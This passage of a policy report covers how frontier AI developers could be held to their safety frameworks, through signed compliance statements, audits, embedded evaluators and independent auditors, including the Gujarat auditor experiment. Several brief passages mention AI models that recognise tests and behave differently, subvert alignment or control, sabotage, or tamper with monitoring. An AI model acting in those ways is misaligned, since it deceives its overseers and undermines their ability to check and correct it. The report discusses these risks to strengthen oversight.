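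Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to make their profits look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The act made many changes at once, including expensive audit requirements, so we can't tell whether the signatures caused this shift. But it suggests that if breaking a promise becomes riskier, AI developers might make fewer promises.

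### Vague promises and misleading truths

The most serious problem with statements of compliance is that a developer can comply with a vague framework by doing very little. If Larkfield's framework only commits it to "consider biological risks as appropriate", its officer can truthfully sign after a ten-minute meeting about those risks. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equally strict rule, so the value of adding a statement of compliance to it would depend on how specific each developer's framework is.

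Even a precise sentence can be true and still give readers the wrong idea. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report told the public that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

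METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that this version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

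So the public report understated the acceleration, mainly by leaving out the company's doubts. An officer could probably have signed the sentence in good conscience, since 1.97 is less than 2. An outsider with access to the private estimate corrected the sentence, which a signature would not have done. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's findings, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

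The correction was slow and hard for anyone else to check. METR published it on November 5, nearly three months after the report came out. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also argued that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

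### What the officer doesn't know

Officers of large companies sign for work they haven't seen, and sometimes nobody in the company has noticed a problem with it. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. An honest officer who declared at the end of 2025 that the filters covered all use would have been wrong.

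Punishing that officer as a liar would be unfair, and most false-statement rules wouldn't do so. But those rules also protect officers who deliberately avoid finding out. Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley addresses this by making officers vouch for the system that brings them information, so ignorance can be evidence of a false certification. A frontier AI law could do the same by requiring the officer to declare who checked that the filters were running, on which products, and when.

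Heavier liability might also make companies less open. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's August report disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. If each sentence of a 186-page report could lead to a prosecution, lawyers would remove many of the useful ones. It seems better to keep the signed statement short and factual, and leave estimates and doubts in a separate report with protection for honest mistakes.

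### When signing becomes routine

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, officers sign certifications with nearly identical wording every quarter, and they probably don't read each one with fresh attention. Having people sign at the top of a form, before they fill it in, doesn't seem to make them more honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that it did, but *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal et al., 2020) failed to reproduce the result, including in a direct replication with 1,235 participants. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence that data in one of its experiments were fabricated.

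Spot checks are more promising. If an official picks three of a statement's ten specific claims at random and asks for the evidence behind them, a single false claim has a 30% chance of being checked. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the SEC to review the filings of every listed company, of which there are thousands, at least once every three years. There are so few large frontier developers that one small office could check every statement every year. The office would need the power to demand records, and it would need staff who could understand them.

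### What Larkfield's officer would sign

Under SB 1047's final text, Larkfield's chief technology officer would have had 30 days after the release to send a statement. Even if Larkfield had finished the test on day 20, a statement reporting full compliance would have been false, because the bill required the risk assessment to come before release. The officer would have had to disclose the lapse or lie to the attorney general. Either way, the model would already have been public, so a rule meant to prevent early releases should require the statement before release.

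In a stronger version, the officer would declare that on a given date Larkfield completed the biological weapons test in its framework, attach the signed test report, and name the person who confirmed it. If the test was unfinished, the officer could file an acknowledgement of noncompliance instead and delay the release.

If the state checks three claims out of ten, a personal loss of about $670,000 would be enough to deter an officer from lying for a $200,000 bonus, compared with $2 million when the chance of detection was one in ten. The company's incentive barely changes, because a 30% chance of California's $1 million fine costs it $300,000 on average, against a $20 million gain. Larkfield would still want the early release and would have good reason to look for an officer willing to sign.

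## How would an audit of a frontier AI developer work?

An auditor independently checks claims like the one Larkfield's officer signed. The most detailed proposal for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would give auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information". Some of its 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers, so they know the work well but also have an interest in audits becoming common.

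### Three questions an auditor could answer

People often call for audits without saying what the auditor should find out. Besides compliance and adequacy, an auditor could assess whether a particular model is safe. Each of these assessments needs different evidence.

| Question | What the auditor needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance: did the developer follow its own framework? | The framework, and dated records of what staff did | Staff released a model before finishing a promised test |
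| Adequacy: is the framework good enough? | Knowledge of the risks, and an outside standard to compare the framework with | The promised test is too easy to reveal the danger |
| Model safety: is this model safe enough? | Tests of the model and its safeguards, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable | The model gives a novice serious help with a weapon |

A developer can comply with its own framework even when the framework is inadequate. Suppose Larkfield had finished its biological weapons test, which consisted of 200 multiple-choice questions about textbook biology. Larkfield had promised in its framework to hold back any model that scored above 90%. The new model scored 84%, so Larkfield complied with the framework when it released the model. But the questions measure what the model knows, not whether a novice could make a weapon with its help. A model that could talk someone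 through a failed laboratory procedure might also score 84%. Larkfield chose both the test and the threshold, and a compliance auditor would have no reason to object to either.

Conversely, Larkfield broke its framework in the original example, but the test it left unfinished may have been a good one.

An auditor can also agree that a model is safe but find that its developer hasn't shown this. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But METR thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since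 the model's release, including its own test results.

### Planning the audit

The auditor and Larkfield first agree on the standard and the scope. In a compliance audit, the standard is the version of Larkfield's framework in force on the release date. Developers revise their frameworks, so an auditor who used the current version could miss a breach or report one that did not happen.

The scope is harder to get right. Brundage and colleagues warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers take the conclusion to cover all of it. An auditor might examine Larkfield's main chatbot and never see a large customer's version, which has weaker safeguards. Or the auditor might test a model with filters that engineers loosen a month later. An audit of the main product could also miss a gap like a real one at Anthropic, where biological weapons filters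 did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and the way its managers make decisions.

Suppose the audit covers all five models that Larkfield released this year. Larkfield promised eight tests for each, so the auditor has forty tests to account for.

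Next, the two sides sign an access agreement. It specifies which records and systems the auditor can see, which staff they can interview, how they must protect the information, and what Larkfield can remove from the public report. It should also let the auditor disclose any refusal to provide access. If Larkfield withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should infer that the records are unfavorable to the company, which they say is what auditors in other fields do. Otherwise, a company with damaging records would benefit from withholding them.

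### Gathering the evidence

The auditor starts with the documents. One of the forty promised tests is a biological weapons test of 300 tasks, which staff must complete before release. The test report is dated March 2, and Larkfield released the model on March 3, so the paperwork is in order.

Interviews are a good way to find errors in the developer's documents. The auditor talks separately to the biologists, the head of testing and the launch manager about the last week before the release. One biologist mentions that the launch moved forward by two weeks and that the team "wrote up what we had". This gives the auditor a reason to check the test log, although it doesn't prove anything.

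If nobody mentions the rush, the auditor may depend on sampling. With N promised tests, of which k are unfinished, an auditor who checks n of them at random finds at least one unfinished test with probability

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of Larkfield's forty tests is unfinished and the auditor checks ten, the chance of finding it is 25%. If four are unfinished, it is about 70%. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding a habit of skipping tests than a single lapse. For the most dangerous risks, the auditor should check every test. Larkfield has only five biological weapons tests, one for each model, so this would be easy.

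The auditor should start from Larkfield's promises and look for a record of each one. An auditor who samples from a list of test reports that Larkfield supplies will miss any promised test that nobody started.

In this case there is a report, so the auditor has to check it against the underlying records. The log shows that Larkfield's staff had run 180 of the 300 tasks by March 2 and never ran the other 120. The computing records are consistent with this, since the test used about 60% of the computing power a full run needs.

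Finally, the auditor re-runs the test or watches Larkfield's staff run it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors reproduce a sample of a company's evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described. The auditor also has to check that the tested model is the one customers use. Even if the full test shows that the model gives no dangerous help, Larkfield still broke its promise, and its managers didn't know on March 3 how the test would turn out.

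### From findings to a public report

The auditor writes up the lapse as a finding that states what Larkfield promised, what its staff did, why, and how serious the difference was. Larkfield can then respond. If it shows that 20 of the missing tasks were duplicates, the auditor should correct the number. Larkfield might also argue that 180 tasks were enough. The auditor can print that argument next to the finding, but shouldn't let Larkfield rewrite the conclusion.

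Financial auditors sum up their work in one of four standard opinions, and AI auditors could use the same ones. A clean opinion means the company met the standard in all important respects. A qualified opinion means it did so with a stated exception. An adverse opinion means it did not meet the standard. A disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge. Larkfield would probably get a qualified opinion for leaving one of forty tests unfinished. If several tests were unfinished, or managers had knowingly put a false date on the report, an adverse opinion would be more appropriate.

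The public report should leave out the 300 tasks themselves, because they could help someone make a weapon and would be useless as a test once published. But readers need to know that Larkfield ran only 180 of them and released the model anyway, so the access agreement should not let Larkfield remove that finding. The company's board would get the full version, and in some cases a regulator would too.

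The auditor would later check whether Larkfield had fixed the problem, for example by programming its release system to block any model with an unfinished test. Other conclusions would need updating too, because developers change their products constantly. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing what changes slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and reviewing releases and incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the settings of a deployed system. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true.

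### How much confidence does an audit deserve?

Two auditors could both report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a small amount of internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
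| 2: moderate | Several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, and interviews across teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
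| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware, and unannounced visits by several audit teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An audit's level describes how much confidence readers can have in its conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 3 auditors try to detect most concealment, for example by accounting for the company's computing power so that it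 can't easily hide a large training run. Level 4 is for situations in which even a very suspicious party needs to be able to trust the result, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

In January 2026, the authors recommended level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally because it was already achievable and matched the best existing practice. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at this level. For that review, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage human efforts in ways that led to catastrophe.

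For developers with the most advanced models, the authors recommended reaching level 2 soon, because it relies less on a company's own statements and covers more of its activities. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, given enough investment in methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought level 3 was very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, though possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

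Level 1 seems too low for a compliance audit. A level 1 auditor would probably believe the March 2 date on Larkfield's test report. A level 2 auditor would be much more likely to open the log, and one example of a level 2 conclusion includes confirming that a company followed its own release procedure. Cost isn't a strong reason to choose a lower level for the largest developers, since $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, though it might be a real burden for a smaller developer. The levels also combine kinds of access that a legislature could require separately. An auditor with complete test logs but no access to the model could have caught Larkfield quite cheaply.

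### How deep should access go?

Until recently, most outside evaluators could only send a model queries and read its answers, which is often called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, an influential 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors should also get white-box access, meaning the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data and the results of internal tests.

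One argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internals is that failing to find a dangerous ability through queries is weak evidence that the model lacks it. An evaluator may ask for help with a weapon in a hundred ways and miss the one that works. With access to the weights, the evaluator can train the model a little further on the dangerous task. If it quickly becomes good at the task, the ability was probably there already, and a criminal who stole the weights could bring it out in the same way. Access short of the weights is also useful, such as letting evaluators use a version without safeguards or read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

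Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes the timing of external testing as well as its depth. Evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught incidents that began much earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally. These risks also depend on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

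How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. To check compliance, the auditor mainly needs documents, logs and interviews. An auditor could not discover that Larkfield skipped 120 tasks by querying the model or inspecting its weights. Access to internals matters most for assessing model safety. Assessing adequacy requires some of each kind of access, because the auditor has to judge whether the developer's tests would find a dangerous ability if the model had one.

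### Confidentiality and security

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Model weights are a valuable target for theft, and competitors could benefit from learning a developer's training methods. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy and export control laws also restrict who can see some of the material.

Every organisation that holds sensitive information is another target for attackers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents that METR considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, and has since spent more on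 security. An evaluator that held a leading developer's model weights would presumably attract more skilled attackers.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on devices that the developer monitors, so that nothing sensitive leaves the building. A developer can show its most sensitive files to only one or two of the auditors. Contracts can make auditors pay for leaks. Software may eventually help as well. The nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that lets both sides of an evaluation keep their information private, but the test used only small models that were not in commercial use.

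This reply is convincing for documents and interviews. It is less convincing for unrestricted access to model weights, because a single theft could be disastrous, but auditors can run most tests on weights without taking a copy. If auditors work on the developer's premises, though, the developer might watch them and learn what they test for. The proposed remedy is a test environment that prevents this.

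### Embedded assessors in 2026

Some developers have recently let outsiders work inside the company, a big change from the usual terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got the model's raw chain of thought and a version with fewer restrictions. But it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

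In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving six METR staff such access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements.

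| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
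| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually explicit terms, and Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good safeguard because the developer then has something to lose by refusing.

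The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, since those may be a developer's most capable models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company, will receive the unredacted findings, but the public won't.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could spot the reasoning behind it. But Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and isn't on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research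 group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

That restriction could matter a lot in a case like Larkfield's, where the biologist who knows that the team "wrote up what we had" is unlikely to repeat it if the company is told about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right on the published terms.

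None of these arrangements is a full audit in the sense Brundage and colleagues propose. Several give assessors the months on site and access to internal records that level 2 requires, but each covers a few questions that the developer and the assessor agreed on, and none systematically checks whether the developer followed its framework. They are also voluntary, and the developers chose the assessors.

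### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included roughly fifteen interviews. METR looked at benchmark results, computing power used for training, staff numbers and how employees used AI.

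METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

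These ranges make a yes-or-no audit difficult. Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a factor of two, and skilled outsiders with 11 weeks of access couldn't say with confidence which side of it the company was on. A framework with a threshold like this should specify how to measure it and what to do when the result is unclear. The cautious rule would be to treat the threshold as crossed once a crossing is plausible. Under that rule, METR's review of the August risk report would have counted as a warning, because METR thought a crossing was plausible.

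Anthropic's redactions, which covered most of the key evidence, are harder to evaluate. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the post, but in return METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, which is much better than a report with undisclosed redactions. But METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right ones.

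If faster AI progress is dangerous, everyone benefits when Anthropic redacts information that could help other developers move faster. But a company would want to keep that information from its competitors anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety. Some assessments need far less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The difference may be that evidence about how fast a company improves its models is unusually sensitive.

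Six weeks before the acceleration study, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, gave three reasons. Developers learn about each other's safety work mostly from what is public, outside scientists can't contribute to safety standards without evidence, and if evaluators publish only their verdicts, nobody can tell which evaluators are good. When evidence has to be redacted, a partial remedy would be to show it to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether they agreed with the first. This would check the first evaluator's judgement without making the secrets public.

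### What standard should auditors use?

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Some are emerging, such as AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to describe its working conditions. AEF-1 helps readers judge an evaluator's independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Neither AEF-1 nor METR's proposal specifies how much risk is acceptable.

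Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. On this view, outsiders should spend less time verifying safety claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists do. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

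Cotra's objection is strong for adequacy and model safety. An auditor who certified today that a frontier model was "safe enough" would be giving a personal judgement that looked like a measurement. The objection is much weaker for compliance, at least where the developer has made specific promises, because an auditor needs no new science to establish, for example, that Larkfield ran 180 of 300 tasks.

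Governments could start with compliance audits and ask auditors to record any weaknesses they notice in the developer's framework, without passing or failing it. If an auditor saw one developer test for biological risks with 200 textbook questions and another run laboratory trials with novices, publishing a comparison of the two tests would help standards writers more than certifying either company.

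## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

If Larkfield hires and pays its own auditor, it can pick a more lenient one next year. An auditor who accurately reports that Larkfield ran only 180 of 300 promised tasks may therefore lose the contract. Any auditor who wants the contract can work out what sort of report would win it, so Larkfield doesn't need to offer a bribe or even complain.

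Suppose Larkfield provides a share s of an auditor's income and will leave after a harsh report. If the auditor writes a lenient report instead, the authorities notice with probability p and ban the auditor from the market. An honest auditor keeps 1 − s of its income, and a lenient one keeps 1 − p on average, so honesty pays only if

p > s.

If Larkfield provides a fifth of the auditor's income, the chance of catching a lenient report has to be above 20% to deter the auditor from writing one. A government can raise that chance by checking auditors' work. It can also stop Larkfield from choosing the auditor or setting the fee. This brings the share of income that depends on pleasing Larkfield close to zero, so even a small chance of detection is enough. Some auditors would report honestly without these measures, but a legislature can't know in advance which ones.

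### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking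 all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
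- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

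| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Audit readings for airborne particles just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Pollution readings within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60%, a difference that could be chance |

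Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

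The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the analysis caps the highest 1% of readings. The researchers also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The bonuses may have had their own effect, because reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when they began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warn that the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

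### What carries over to frontier AI?

Gujarat already had accreditation, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, yet its auditors still submitted false readings on a large scale. A legislature that adopts only those safeguards for AI should expect them to do little. In the inequality, p was close to zero, even though each plant was probably a small share of an auditor's income, since one audit team could take up to 15 plants a year.

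There may be only about five frontier AI developers to audit, so an auditor that split its work equally among them would get about 20% of its income from each.

Central payment would be easy to copy. If a thorough audit cost $1 million, auditing five developers once a year would cost $5 million, about what Anthropic earns in 40 minutes. A small levy on developers could pay for the audits and for some re-checking.

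Re-checks would work well for facts, since two auditors who count the completed tasks in Larkfield's test log should get similar numbers. If five developers had each promised forty tests, re-checking 20% of them would mean forty re-checks a year. But two competent auditors could reasonably disagree on a matter of judgment, such as whether a biological weapons test was hard enough to be useful. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would try to guess the other's answer, so accuracy bonuses should cover only factual findings.

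Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. A lottery among three or four organisations could send experts on deceptive models to audit tests for biological weapons risks. An auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings like this. But a lottery isn't essential, because an official who matched auditors to developers by skill would also take the choice away from Larkfield.

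Evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as money. An organisation that wants to study Larkfield's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with Larkfield even if it charges the company nothing. A central pool wouldn't solve this, so the law would also have to guarantee access for whichever auditor the official appoints.

### Four ways to appoint an auditor

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Cost |
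|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires anyone it likes | Weak, because the developer can replace a strict auditor | Potentially high, since the developer can approach the best specialists | Fast | The audit fee |
| The developer hires from an accredited list | Slightly better, because an auditor can lose its accreditation | A guaranteed minimum, but the list may be short | Slow to set up, then fast | The fee, plus the cost of running the list |
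| A regulator assigns an accredited auditor | Strong, if the money comes from a central pool | Depends on how well officials match auditors to developers | Slower, because officials must check for conflicts | A levy on developers |
| Government staff do the audit | Strong towards the developer, weaker towards politicians | Hard to recruit at government salaries | Very slow to build, then fast | Taxes or fees |

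Letting the developer hire any auditor it likes is the quickest way to start, and OpenAI and Anthropic choose their outside assessors this way. But it gives auditors an incentive to go easy on the developer that hires them. Requiring the developer to choose from an accredited list keeps out incompetent firms, but it can still pick the most lenient firm on the list.

Government auditors don't risk losing a client, but they may lack the time or skill to do the work. In Gujarat, the High Court introduced private audits because official inspections seemed to have failed. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, when assessing medical devices that use AI, has largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks on limited data. A government team auditing Larkfield could do the same if nobody on the team could read the test logs.

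Having a regulator assign the auditors looks like the best arrangement for compliance audits, because it draws on private expertise without letting the developer choose the auditor. Larkfield would need a right to object, for example if the auditor also advised a competitor. The regulator should accept objections only on listed grounds, because a developer that could reject auditors freely would soon be choosing its own.

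At least one developer, Anthropic, supports part of this. In a policy framework published in June 2026, it suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, and proposed exploring licences for them. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the framework.

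Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it would want an accurate audit. The argument makes sense for ordinary losses, such as when a faulty product harms a customer's business, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer normally caps what it will pay and has little reason to care about damage above the cap.

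### Conflict rules and rotation

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each one below 15%, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit. A better solution may be to have a large accounting or security firm lead the audit, with AI specialists as subcontractors, since losing Larkfield as a client would barely affect such a firm's income. The specialists would depend more on Larkfield's fees, so the lead firm would have to be able to check their work.

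Owning shares is another common conflict of interest, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares. A complete ban could leave too few qualified auditors, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

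The prospect of a job with the audited company could also compromise an auditor's independence. California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version dropped both fixed periods. It prohibits auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, and from having relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could apparently finish Larkfield's audit on Friday and apply for a job there on Monday. This is a serious gap because leading developers pay so well, though a long ban might deter good people from becoming auditors.

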